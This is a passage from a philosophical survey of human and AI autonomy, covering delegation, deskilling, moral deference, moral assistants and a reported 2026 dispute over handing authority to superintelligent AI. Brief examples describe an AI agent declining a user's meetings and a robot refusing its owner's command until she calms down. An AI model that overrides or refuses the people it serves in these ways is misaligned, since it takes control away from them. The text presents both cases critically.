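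*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates agency from autonomy. A system's *agency* is its capacity to form an intention, in a loose sense, and carry it out. Its *autonomy* is how far its developers have designed it to operate without its user's involvement. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that can browse the web and run code but keeps asking its user for advice has more agency and less autonomy.

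Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. The table applies the levels to one of their examples, in which a user asks an agent to research the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | Who does the work | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the research, and the agent helps on request | Directs everything |
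| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent divide the work between them | Edits the agent's work or takes it over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the research, and asks the user for advice | Comments, pauses the agent or requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone unless it gets stuck or needs permission | Approves or rejects actions and supplies passwords |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything | Reads activity logs and can use an emergency off-switch |

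They argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user at every step, or let a weak one run alone on a simple task. However, the test they propose doesn't fully separate autonomy from capability. Testers would first let the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then add user involvement until it succeeded, and assign a level based on the least involvement it needed. An agent too weak to finish alone could therefore get the same level as a capable agent designed to ask for advice.

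A level describes the role that developers intended for the user, which may differ from the user's role in practice. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will lose interest and approve everything, which would in effect turn a level 4 agent into a level 5 agent. The override arrangement for the hospital bed also has no obvious place on the scale. Unlike a level 4 agent, the system doesn't wait for approval, but the doctor can reverse a single allocation, which a level 5 user cannot do.

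### Authenticity, agency and competence

*Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2023) divides human autonomy into two dimensions. *Authenticity* means that a person's beliefs, values and reasons are her own, and don't result from manipulation or other distorting influences. *Agency*, in Prunkl's sense, means that she can act on them, which requires real options.

AI can damage either dimension of autonomy without damaging the other. Advertising that exploits a voter's fears may distort what she wants while leaving her free to vote for anyone. A patient denied health care by a biased algorithm may know exactly what she wants but be unable to get it. Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, illustrates the need for options with Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit, who can choose only when to eat, sleep or scratch his left ear. Nobody has tampered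 with the man's values, but none of these choices lets him govern his life.

Autonomy also requires certain skills and attitudes, which philosophers call *competency conditions*. Formosa's examples include the ability to reflect critically on one's values, adopt goals and imagine being different, as well as self-respect and trust in one's own ability to act. A doctor with firm values and full authority to overrule an AI system may still never do so because she no longer trusts her own judgement.

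Philosophers disagree about what makes a value someone's own. On *procedural* accounts, this depends on how the person relates to the value or came to hold it, whatever its content. Harry Frankfurt holds that people act autonomously when they act on desires they want to have. John Christman asks whether a person who reflected critically on a desire and its origins would still accept it without feeling alienated from it.

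Critics of procedural accounts often discuss a 1950s housewife who sincerely believes that women should obey their husbands because her upbringing left her unable to see what is wrong with that belief. She wants to have the desires she has, so she seems to pass Frankfurt's test for autonomy. *Substantive* accounts avoid this result by also requiring autonomous people to hold certain values. Some Kantian versions, for example, require them to value the dignity of every rational agent, including themselves. Formosa notes that defenders of substantive accounts then have trouble justifying their choice of values.

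The choice of an account of autonomy affects how to test an AI system. Prunkl concludes from Christman's work that researchers can't tell whether a system is manipulative just by watching what users do. They also need to let users reflect and then ask them whether they endorse their decisions. On a substantive account, even a sincere endorsement might not be enough.

### Losing autonomy without coercion

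People sometimes change what they want to match what they can get. Jon Elster calls this *adaptive preference formation*, and his example is the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them. Prunkl lists this process among the ways AI could affect authenticity, since recommendation algorithms determine in advance which options people see.

Suppose the software for allocating intensive-care beds offers a doctor two rules, one that favours the patient who would benefit most and one that favours the patient who is worst off. She used to give some weight to how long each patient had waited, but after a year with the software she no longer thinks waiting time matters. Nobody threatened or deceived her, and she is comfortable with her new view.

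On Frankfurt's account, she may be fully autonomous, because she wants to have the preference she has. On Christman's, her autonomy depends on how she would react if she understood that she had stopped caring about waiting time because the software left it out. On a substantive account, it would also depend on whether ignoring waiting time is itself objectionable.

She might also have changed her mind for a good reason, perhaps because she noticed that patients with better connections get onto the waiting list sooner. The hospital could restore the missing option, explain why it had been absent and ask her again. If she still rejected it and could say why, she had probably learned something. If she went straight back to using it, the software had probably shaped her preference.

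### Prunkl's argument against a trade-off

Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, compared six prominent sets of AI principles and found that four explicitly included autonomy. They describe delegation to AI as giving up some decision-making power, and warn that growing machine autonomy may undermine human autonomy. They therefore propose a "decide-to-delegate" model, in which humans keep the power to choose which decisions to hand over. Humans may delegate for strong reasons, such as better results, but should always be able to take the decision back.

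Prunkl argues that there is no inherent trade-off between human autonomy and the autonomy of systems, and considers authenticity and agency separately. Whether a system threatens authenticity depends on how it influences people. A recommendation algorithm may manipulate people into staying on a website longer than they would approve of on reflection, while a medical system may help a doctor notice her own biases. Either system could run with or without supervision.

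On agency, Prunkl starts with an example of delegation between friends. Sarah is unusually busy, so she asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping and lets him choose what to buy. She hasn't given up her autonomy, because nobody forced her to ask him or to eat what he bought. Prunkl concludes that delegation, including delegation to AI, is compatible with autonomy if it is voluntary and rests on informed consent.

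Prunkl accepts that autonomous systems can harm human autonomy, and that some of the risks may grow as more people use them. But Prunkl argues that such harm comes mainly from how people use and deploy the systems, and from the unpredictability of some of them, rather than from their running without supervision.

This argument shows that more system autonomy doesn't have to mean less human autonomy, but it would be almost as worrying if it often did. If organisations usually adopt autonomous systems to save on the staff who would have listened to complaints, people will often lose some control over their lives. Unpredictability is also hard to treat separately from system autonomy, because an unpredictable system that waits for approval before each step is much less dangerous than one that doesn't.

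### Harder cases of delegation

Suppose Sarah has no time to shop and must ask John for help. Prunkl argues that dependence doesn't by itself remove autonomy, since everyone depends on electricity and on other people. The test is whether the dependence is legitimate and morally defensible. This avoids the absurd result that nobody is autonomous, but it doesn't account for Sarah's lack of alternatives. Even if her dependence on John is entirely legitimate, she would have more agency if she could also order a delivery.

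Pressure can also come from an institution. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient who requests opioid painkillers might be addicted. A doctor who prescribes more than the system advises can be labelled an overprescriber and risks losing her licence or being prosecuted. The system only gives advice, so it has little autonomy, but the doctor is hardly free to disagree with it. Her case supports Prunkl's view that the two kinds of autonomy can vary independently, and it shows that keeping a system's autonomy low is not enough to protect the people who use it.

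Delegation may also be uninformed. Sarah probably knows roughly how John shops, but if a supermarket secretly paid him to buy its products, she would not know what she had agreed to. Floridi and Cowls hold that people who decide whether to delegate must know how the AI would act in their place. This can't mean knowing every choice in advance, because delegating would then have little point. It seems reasonable to expect them to know what the system aims at, where it tends to fail and whose interests it serves.

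If John buys the wrong food for Sarah, she can shop for herself next week. Other delegations are harder to reverse. Floridi and Cowls give the example of a pilot who can turn off the autopilot and regain full control of the aircraft. Turning it off only helps if the pilot can still fly by hand. Someone who has relied on a system for years may still have the right to take back a decision but no longer have the skill to make it.

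A delegated decision may also affect someone other than the person who delegated it. Prunkl mentions automated decisions about loans, which can seriously limit what applicants can do. The bank chose to delegate these decisions, not the applicants. Prunkl would locate the harm in the applicants' lost options, which they would also lose if a human clerk refused the same loans. But an applicant might have been able to explain a gap in her income to the clerk, and she loses that chance if the system decides autonomously and no person reviews her case.

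Prunkl raises a related problem for the decide-to-delegate model. Floridi and Cowls say that humans should keep the power to decide, but "humans" could mean users, operators, citizens or everyone. If it means the bank's managers, they satisfy the principle by choosing the software and keeping the power to switch it off. If it means the applicants, each should be able to ask for a human decision. If it means citizens, they might decide through legislation whether banks may use such software. Floridi and Cowls acknowledge that people don't have equal power to make or delegate decisions, but their principle doesn't specify whose choice should prevail.

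### Trivial and important decisions

Formosa also argues that machines can gain autonomy without people losing it. In one example, Sally, who can't move around by herself, wants a cup of tea while she reads a novel. Steering a robot across the room by remote control would give her more control over the robot but less time to read. A robot that finds its own way gives her more autonomy, because she can spend her time on what she values. In another example, Sam's robot chooses his shirt and orders his taxi without asking, which leaves him free to read documents before a meeting.

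Formosa distinguishes three ways of dividing decisions between people and robots. In an *opt-in* design, the robot acts only if its user asks, for example by giving advice about clothes. In an *opt-out* design, it acts unless the user stops it. After an apparent fall, it might call an ambulance if she doesn't cancel within ten seconds. In a *no-way-out* design, the user can't intervene, as when a robot keeps sending its location to the manufacturer. These differences may disappear in practice if the user follows whatever the robot suggests.

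According to Formosa, users lose some autonomy when they hand over important decisions, even if they opt in. Someone who lets a robot choose whom she dates or which school her child attends has less control over a significant part of her life. Delegating may still be justified, because the robot might choose a better school.

Formosa's view seems to conflict with Prunkl's claim that voluntary, informed delegation doesn't mean giving up autonomy. The two views can be partly reconciled. Sarah's choice to ask John is autonomous, and so is a parent's choice to let a robot pick a school. But an autonomous choice can leave a person with less autonomy afterwards, as when someone freely signs a contract that restricts her for ten years. Prunkl's own definition of agency includes taking charge of important aspects of one's life, so it somewhat supports Formosa's view.

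On Formosa's view, a lot depends on which decisions are important, and people differ about this. Sam doesn't care which shirt he wears, but a fashion designer might. A parent may care very much that her child gets a good education but not want to compare schools herself. If she reviews the robot's choice and can reject it, she has probably given up little autonomy. The research leader whose AI agent declined her students' meetings shows the opposite risk. Each refusal seemed trivial, but together they affected something she cared about.

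Some systems might increase one dimension of autonomy at the expense of the other. Formosa imagines a robot that detects very strong emotion in its owner and refuses to carry out a serious command until she has had time to calm down. Her eventual choice may reflect her values better, but until then the robot stops her from acting on her decision. Anyone who defends such a robot must explain why this isn't paternalism, especially if she never agreed to the delay.

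### Autonomy in skilled work

A person can lose autonomy even when she makes every decision herself and uses AI only for advice. Buijsman and colleagues study *domain-specific autonomy*, the capacity to govern one's own actions within an area of skill. They think AI can weaken both a person's competence and the authenticity of her values in that area. A radiologist, for example, might become less autonomous at work but not at home.

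Competence depends partly on noticing when a tool fails. Someone can see or feel that a shovel is broken, and radiologists learn to recognise when a patient has not held their breath during an MRI scan. AI systems often give no such sign. A wrong output may look like a right one and come with a high confidence score, so users can't tell when to rely on it and when to stop and think. They may feel that the work is going well while their decisions take them further from their goals.

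Someone could object that a doctor who follows bad advice from an AI system has simply made a mistake, and that people can make mistakes autonomously. This seems right about a single error. The objection is weaker when a doctor makes hundreds of decisions without being able to tell good advice from bad, because she then has little ability to direct her work towards what she values.

Competence can also decline over time. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study in which financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and were less able to work unaided. In another study, students gave worse feedback on one another's work after researchers removed the AI tool that had been helping them. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that this study didn't measure long-term effects. They don't regard every lost skill as a problem. Few people now need to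 be as good at mental arithmetic as people were before calculators, and a programmer may reasonably give up some ability to code alone if she achieves more with AI. They worry much more about people losing the ability to make decisions or form their own values.

Their argument about values starts from the idea that a person can judge whether a change in her values suits her only if she can become aware of it. In one experiment they describe, participants wrote about social media with help from a language model biased for or against it. Afterwards, the participants' own opinions tended to match the model's. Only 10% of participants detected the bias when it agreed with their existing opinion, compared with 30% when it disagreed. In another experiment, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI system kept making its errors after researchers removed it.

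These experiments are good evidence that AI can influence people without their noticing. They are weaker evidence of lasting changes in values, because the image study included only one unaided task and misclassifying an image is an error of judgement, not of values. Buijsman and colleagues only hypothesise that small influences add up to inauthentic values. It is also unclear how easily a person must be able to notice a change in their values for those values to count as authentic. The writers could have noticed the model's influence if somebody had told them about it, and people pick up many values from parents and colleagues without noticing at the time.

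To make failures easier to notice, Buijsman and colleagues propose warnings that give users a reason to doubt an output. A system could warn a doctor that her patient is very unlike the patients in its training data. NarxCare could flag prescriptions from a vet, since it can count a pet's painkillers as a sign of addiction in the owner. Buijsman and colleagues expect less from current methods of explaining AI outputs, which have generally not helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

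They also recommend giving people tasks of their own instead of making them correct an AI system's work. In one study, consultants' problem-solving was 23% worse when a language model wrote the first draft of their reports than when they wrote the reports themselves. In a breast-screening study, a radiologist and an AI system examined images independently, and a patient had further tests if either found signs of cancer. Screening became more sensitive. The radiologist kept using her skills, but she did not have the final say, because the AI system could send a patient for tests even if she had found nothing.

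When people and AI systems have to work on the same task, as in programming, Buijsman and colleagues suggest regular practice without AI, similar to the training that pilots must repeat. They know of no studies that test whether this practice helps people deal with hidden failures.

*Positive friction* is a proposal to protect people's values by deliberately slowing a user down so that she reflects. A second proposal is for systems to adapt to users with different values, since many language models mainly reflect Western ones. These measures could work against each other. A system that agrees with its user may give her little reason to examine her views, even if it often makes her pause.

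### Questions for assessing an arrangement

Prunkl suggests asking whether a system distorts people's beliefs, motivations or decisions without justification, and whether it limits their basic freedoms and opportunities or prevents them from carrying out important decisions. The distinctions above make it possible to ask more specific questions:

- Whose autonomy is at stake? It may be the user's, or that of someone who never chose to use the system.
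- Is the problem with authenticity or agency?
- Which decision does the system affect, and how important is it to that person?
- Does the effect happen at one moment or build up over time?
- Can the person take the decision back, and does she still have the time and skill to make it?

The table applies these questions to a doctor who must allocate the last intensive-care bed. She may make the decision with the system's advice, set the system's rule beforehand, or be able to override the system's choice.

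| Question about the doctor | Advisory | Rule | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can she act on her values in this case? | Yes, she chooses the patient | Only through the rule she set | Yes, if she intervenes in time |
| Does the result reflect her own values? | Yes, unless the ranking hides a criterion she would reject | Yes, if she thought the rule through and it suits the case | Perhaps not, if developers chose the criterion |
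| What might change over time? | She may adopt the ranking's priorities without noticing | She may lose practice at judging individual cases | She may stop checking allocations |
| What can she take back? | Her choice, until treatment starts | The rule, for later patients | The allocation, until treatment starts |

The system has the least autonomy in the advisory arrangement, but the doctor doesn't necessarily have the most, because she may be tired and follow an unexplained ranking. A rule she chose carefully may reflect her values better, but it has the drawback Formosa describes, because she gives up the chance to notice that tonight's patients are an exception.

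The allocation matters far more to the patients than to the doctor. All three arrangements could satisfy the decide-to-delegate principle if it protects the doctor's power to choose, but if it protects the patients' power, none satisfies it by default, because neither patient agreed to let a system rank or choose between them.

Only one patient can have the bed, whoever decides. But before anyone ranks the patients, the hospital can ask each of them whether they want intensive care. Patient B might prefer not to spend what could be her last days on a ventilator, in which case there is no conflict over the bed. A survival estimate contains no information about that preference. Her family could also ask for a review, but only if someone tells them, while the bed is still free, how the hospital made the choice.

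## Whether moral judgement may be handed to AI

If two patients want the last intensive-care bed, someone has to choose between them. The doctor could ask her AI system for survival estimates, or ask it who should get the bed. The second request is for a moral judgement, and philosophers disagree about whether people should accept such judgements even from one another.

### Four roles for an AI system

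An AI system can contribute to a moral decision in four ways. The table applies them to the bed example, in which patient A would gain more from the bed and patient B is worse off without it.

| Role | What the system does | What is left to the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies facts | Reports the four survival estimates | Choosing what matters and who gets the bed |
| Questions her reasoning | Asks why she gives no weight to how long B has waited | The same choice, after more thought |
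| Recommends a verdict | Tells her to give the bed to A | Accepting or rejecting the verdict |
| Decides | Allocates the bed to A | Nothing, unless she can intervene |

The first three roles all fit the advisory arrangement, so it isn't very informative to say that a system "only advises".

The roles also shade into one another. A list of patients sorted by expected benefit looks like a set of facts, but the sorting already favours one moral rule. "Are you sure you want to pass over the sicker patient?" is a question that comes close to a recommendation. If the doctor accepts every recommendation, the system is in effect deciding. (How often people follow moral advice from AI is a matter for experiments.)

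### Moral deference between people

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a student who can't follow his professor's argument for a moral conclusion but adopts the conclusion on the professor's authority. The student is showing *moral deference*, which is adopting a moral judgement because another party holds it, without understanding the reasons for it.

Deferring to others on facts seems harmless compared with deferring to them on moral questions. In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen describes someone who learns about the arctic foxes of Kamchatka from a friend and still cites the friend twenty years later. Nobody would mind that. But if he had also believed for twenty years that hunting the foxes to extinction was wrong, only because the friend had told him so, something would seem to be missing.

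Pessimists about moral deference think it is generally a bad idea. Alison Hills, the best known of them, writes that adults have "strong reasons neither to trust moral testimony nor to defer to moral experts", though she allows for exceptions. Her main argument is that deference can pass on moral knowledge but not moral understanding. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) explain in *Rage against the authority machines* that someone who has heard that stealing from a friend is wrong, but doesn't understand why, may not recognise what is wrong in a new case involving theft and can't justify himself to other people.

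Other pessimists give different reasons. Sarah McGrath discusses how hard it is to identify moral experts. Robert Howell thinks that if someone becomes vegan only because a philosopher friend says it is right, they behave well without developing the character that the behaviour seems to express. Iskra Fileva argues that people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgement, since those who don't are free-riding on those who do.

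Optimists reply that the pessimists neglect the people whom a bad decision would harm. David Enoch argues that everyone has a duty to reduce the risk of wronging others, and that deferring to a better judge can fulfil it. Paulina Sliwa also defends moral testimony as a way to make better decisions. Suppose a new doctor misjudges what she owes to 15 in every 100 dying patients, while an experienced colleague misjudges only 5. If the new doctor relies on her own judgement instead of deferring to her colleague, she wrongs ten more patients in every 100, and they gain nothing from her independence.

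Knutzen takes an intermediate position, arguing that how people sustain a moral belief matters more than how they acquire it. Williams's student does nothing very wrong if he accepts the professor's conclusion in class and later works out the reasons, but he does worse if he never thinks about it again. There is a presumption against moral deference, which remains even when other reasons outweigh it. The new doctor may therefore be right to defer tonight and still have a duty to find out why her colleague was right.

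That duty has limits. Knutzen says that deferring in the first place is appropriate only when the matter is urgent, because otherwise a person can suspend belief and keep thinking. People also need the ability to reflect, and they sometimes have more important things to do. Reflection may lead someone away from a correct verdict, so the case for independent thought doesn't rest on accuracy alone.

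A colleague can usually help the new doctor fulfil the duty by explaining her reasons afterwards. An AI system can also produce an explanation, but it may not describe what actually led to the output. The explanation could still contain good reasons, which the doctor can assess for herself, but she can't assume that those reasons account for the system's track record.

### Reliability as a reason to defer

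Many people think that a sufficiently reliable AI system deserves deference, at least about facts. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines the strongest version of this idea, *AI preemptionism*, which holds that when a system is known to be a reliable authority on a subject, its output should replace the user's own reasons, not just add to them. Lange sets out the case for preemptionism but rejects the view.

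The case for deferring to AI rests on track records. Suppose a doctor and an AI system each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about diagnoses. She is right 80% of the time, the system is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. On average, they will disagree on 23 questions, and the system will be right on 19 of those. If she always follows the system, she will get about 95 answers right. If she instead sides with herself in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she will get about 87 or 88 right.

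Lange objects that even an excellent system may have missed something the user knows, and that its general success tempts the user to assume it has already considered her reasons. AI systems also rarely show hesitation or other signs of trouble that would alert her to an error. If a system gives only an answer, a doctor who discards her own reasons has no others to replace them.

Lange therefore favours a *total evidence* view, on which the AI's output is a weighty reason among others. The user defers by default but withholds or reconsiders deference under any of four conditions:

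- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

In the example, the doctor might override the system in just three of the 23 disagreements, because she knows something about those patients that isn't in their records. If she is right twice and wrong once, her total rises from 95 to 96. The gain depends on choosing the exceptions well. Lange adds that the view keeps experts engaged and so protects their skills, but this seems optimistic, because a doctor who rightly defers in almost every case gets little practice at the reasoning she needs to recognise the exceptions.

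Lange writes about expert knowledge in fields such as medicine and finance, and the argument is hard to extend to morality. The hospital can check a survival estimate against what happened, but not a claim that patient A deserved the bed more than patient B. Testers could measure how often the system agrees with ethicists, the public or the doctor's own considered view, but agreement would not show that the system is right, because they could all be wrong.

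Lange's own conditions would also rule out deference on most contested moral questions. Thoughtful people disagree about whether to save the most lives or help the worst-off first, and there is no track record showing that either side is less reliable, so it is hard to say that the system's judgement is more reliable than that of the people who disagree with it.

Some moral performance can be tested, though. If a doctor's choices change with a patient's insurer and an AI system's don't, the system lacks one of the doctor's faults. Testers can also check how well the system applies a rule that people have chosen. A good record on such tests would be a reason to rely on the system to apply the rule, but not to choose it.

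### Assistants that apply a user's principles

Philosophers have proposed several kinds of *artificial moral assistant*, a system meant to improve people's moral decisions. The most ambitious would make moral judgements in people's place. James Gips suggested that machines might reason better than people about morality because they are tireless, consistent and impartial. Eric Dietrich argued that morally superior machines should eventually replace humanity. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* that designers of such a system would have to choose a moral theory for it, and there is no consensus on which one is right.

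Julian Savulescu, Hannah Maslen and Alberto Giubilini avoid part of this problem by letting users supply the values. The assistant then recommends whatever best fits those values, and warns users about things that could distort their judgement, such as their mental or physical state. If the doctor had told it that she cares most about the worst-off, it would recommend patient B, and it might also warn her that she hasn't slept for twenty hours.

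Galatolo and colleagues object that this assistant could become an echo chamber, helping people with bad principles to follow them more faithfully. Giubilini and Savulescu would exclude some principles from the start, but whoever decides what to exclude is taking a moral position, so the lack of consensus is a problem again. Landes and colleagues add that people tend to think their own values are better than other people's, and may readily obey a machine that repeats those values back to them.

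The objection is less serious when someone has sound values but fails to live up to them. A doctor who sincerely believes that insurance shouldn't matter would want to know if her last fifty decisions had favoured well-insured patients. An assistant that applied her own principles could show her this, even though it would never lead her to question them.

### Assistants that question the user

Landes and colleagues distinguish *authority machines*, which tell people what to do, from *inspiration machines*, which prompt people to think, and they prefer the second kind. Similarly, a friend can tell someone that it is raining, or point at the window and let her look for herself.

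Landes and colleagues think the best candidate is the Socratic assistant proposed by Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers, which questions users and gives them considerations to weigh. One advantage is that a question or remark can help even if its source is unreliable. Landes and colleagues imagine a biologist whose colleague always jokes that she has messed up her statistics. One day the joke makes her think back to her draft, and she spots a real mistake. Similarly, a doctor could learn from an AI system's question without treating the system as an authority on ethics.

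But the prompt has to seem worth considering. The biologist might ignore the joke most days but take the same remark seriously from a statistician. Landes and colleagues accept that designers must give an assistant enough credibility for people to engage with it, but not so much that they just obey. Phrasing alone won't achieve this, since people may treat a pointed question as an instruction or argue with a plain assertion. An assistant could also steer users by raising considerations on only one side.

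Galatolo and colleagues support the Socratic approach but criticise its inventors for not specifying how the assistant should reason. They propose that it start with abstract values such as fairness, work out what each requires in the situation, and then compare the likely consequences of each action with those requirements. They tested openly available language models on this kind of reasoning and found large differences between them. The models were particularly weak at *abductive* reasoning, which means inferring the most plausible explanation rather than a conclusion that strictly follows. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

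### Whether moral skill decays

Critics of moral assistants often warn of *moral deskilling*, a term associated with the philosopher Shannon Vallor. People learn through practice to notice what matters in a situation and to act on it. If a machine does this for them, they practise less and their skill fades. Landes and colleagues compare this to people losing their sense of direction when they rely on satellite navigation. They add that users who lost access to the assistant would be no better at moral decisions than before they had it, and perhaps worse.

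Losing some skills is acceptable when it lets people gain others, as when a driver gives up map-reading and has time to think about something else. Vallor, like Landes and colleagues, denies that this applies to morality, because they regard moral skill as valuable in itself and part of being human. On their view, becoming a better cook would not make up for being unable to act justly without help.

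The mechanism is plausible, but the navigation research concerns spatial memory and doesn't show whether moral skill would fade, or how quickly. People would still face moral questions at home and at work that they never put to a machine. Much also depends on whether the assistant issues verdicts, which gives users less practice, or questions them, which could give them more than they would otherwise get.

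Deskilling is also a stronger objection to habitual deference than to a single act of it. Patient B would have reason to complain if the doctor made a worse decision about her to stay in practice. A hospital could instead have its doctors argue with a Socratic assistant during the day, when they are reviewing the allocation rule and nobody is waiting for a bed. That would fit Knutzen's view that people may defer under pressure if they do the thinking later.

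### Susienka's argument for a human decision

Most objections so far would weaken if AI systems became more accurate or better at teaching. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka argues that something is lost when an AI system makes certain decisions, even if it always reaches the verdict that human experts would.

Susienka considers high-stakes decisions between people who already have obligations to each other, such as a judge and a defendant or a doctor and a patient. These decisions call for *recognition respect*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect owed to people simply because they are people. To show it, somebody must *bear the moral weight* of the decision, which means endorsing the judgement for this particular person while knowing what it will mean for their life. A judge who reads out a computed sentence without endorsing it has not taken responsibility for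 it.

The worry about responsibility gaps arises mainly when something goes wrong, but Susienka's complaint applies even to correct decisions. Her complaint also concerns the people who hand decisions over. Judges who regularly face defendants have to keep asking whether the law and its punishments are just, and citizens who leave such questions to machines may stop thinking of their society as theirs to shape.

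Susienka argues that an AI agent cannot itself bear the weight of a moral decision, because it lacks self-consciousness, emotion and the vulnerability that people share. Susienka adds that even a machine that had these would not have the same relationship to the patient as her doctor does. The second argument is safer because it doesn't depend on what future systems will be like.

Susienka also argues that AI systems judge people by statistics about others who resemble them, but a patient can say, "I deserve a judgment about my case". This point is weaker, because doctors also rely on statistics about similar patients, and a system with a patient's full record may know more about her case than a doctor who met her an hour ago.

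Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, reaches a similar conclusion from the ethics of care, which starts from people's dependence on one another. On this view, a decision lacks legitimacy, even if it raises total welfare, unless someone can explain it to those it harmed, apologise to them and repair what can be repaired. Parks thinks AI should extend people's ability to care for others rather than act independently, much as a prosthetic limb is valuable because it restores a person's ability to act.

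### When the AI would save more lives

Susienka's argument is hardest to accept when more people die because a human makes the decision. Suppose a group of hospitals has agreed to give each contested bed to the patient whose chance of survival it would raise most. Across 1,000 such decisions, 700 of the patients competing for beds survive when doctors choose unaided. If the AI system chose, 730 would survive, because its estimates are better.

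The hospitals can get much of that benefit without letting the system decide. If the doctors see its estimates and make the choice themselves, perhaps 720 patients survive. That is ten fewer than if the system decided, rather than thirty fewer. These ten die because doctors sometimes depart from good estimates for bad reasons.

Ten deaths are still a lot to accept for the sake of recognition. The patients who would die are owed respect too, and many patients would presumably accept a computed decision in exchange for a better chance of survival. Susienka concedes that AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered, and that some people may prefer it, for example if human judges have treated them with bias. She asks societies to decide through public debate where people should have a right to a human decision, and to be honest about what they lose where people have no such right.

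The hospitals could also let the system choose but require a doctor to read the case, accept responsibility for relying on the system, and tell patient B's family herself. Susienka doubts that human sign-off is enough because people under pressure to follow a system rarely override it and may end up as scapegoats, which is a good reason to distrust a signature alone. But a doctor who understands the rule and believes in it could honestly tell the family why the hospital uses it and that they may hold her accountable. She could not tell them that she had weighed the two patients' claims herself, so part of what Susienka values would still be missing.

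Some decisions leave no time for a person to intervene. Susienka sets aside self-driving cars and autonomous weapons partly because people often can't retake control in time. Parks describes the experimental Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its sensors detected her six seconds before the impact, but its designers had suppressed emergency braking unless the safety driver intervened, and the driver was not paying enough attention. Leaving the decision to brake to a human showed the pedestrian no respect. In such cases, people can take moral responsibility only beforehand, when they design the system and choose its rules, and afterwards, when they face those it has harmed.

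The example of the beds also depends on the hospitals having chosen the rule. They judge decisions by how many patients survive, and more survive when the system decides. If the hospitals asked it to choose between saving the most lives and helping the worst-off, it would have no comparable record, and Enoch's argument for deferring to the more reliable judge would be much weaker.

### The dispute among AI companies in November 2026

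In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly about a much larger handover. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on 25 November that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI (AI that would far surpass human intelligence), and in many cases should. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. According to them, the reasoning is that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone. Supporters compare handing over control to giving up driving once self-driving cars are clearly safer. Their reasoning is close to Enoch's argument, applied to a whole society.

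Leaders of rival companies had already spoken against the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, Altman also said that offering people a cure for cancer in return for all their agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch".

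Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In his reply, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he distinguished governing a society from completing a task. He wrote that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea", and that people should never trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He had a "mixed" view of automating tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thought it would save many lives but might need limits where it threatened jobs or where people would rather do the work themselves.

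Amodei also accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, sided with him against the slogans. Critics could point to Amodei's remark in February that, where lives and safety are at stake, people would "really want to turn it over" to AI. The Straits Times noted that his reply did not address his previous remarks. Those remarks fit his distinction if he meant handing over tasks, and Mills reports that he has also said people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

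The dispute is about AI that makes decisions. Nobody objected to AI that supplies facts, and Amodei favours AI that helps citizens resolve conflicts and find common ground, which is closer to informing and questioning them than to deciding for them. A self-driving car also decides, but only how to reach a destination that somebody else has chosen, whereas a government decides which goals to pursue and whose interests come first.

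Amodei's argument about governance does not depend on AI governing badly. He compared it to the case against autocracy, which he thinks would hold even if autocrats made better decisions. Susienka also objects to AI making some decisions it would get right, but the two would exclude AI from different decisions. Allocating one hospital bed looks like a task rather than governing, so Amodei's distinction alone gives no reason to keep it from AI. For Susienka, it is the sort of decision that needs a person. If one system chose the allocation rule for every hospital in a country, that would look much more like governing.

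Handing AI many separate tasks can also add up to handing it something like government. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argues this in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his own views, not the company's. If AI runs businesses better than people do, he argues, competition will push owners to "take their hands off the wheel", and humans could lose their leading place in the economy without anyone having voted for it. Ball thinks people should keep that place. *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critical article in The Harvard Salient, says he bases their claim to it on humanity's history of building civilisation. The article agrees with his conclusion but argues that he needs to explain what makes human rule worth keeping.

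People can agree that humans should stay in charge without having a way to ensure it. *Being Against Handoverism*, a post on the blog thezvi, reports that the AI researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak also reject a handover, but expresses doubt that any AI company has a workable alternative other than not building superintelligent AI.

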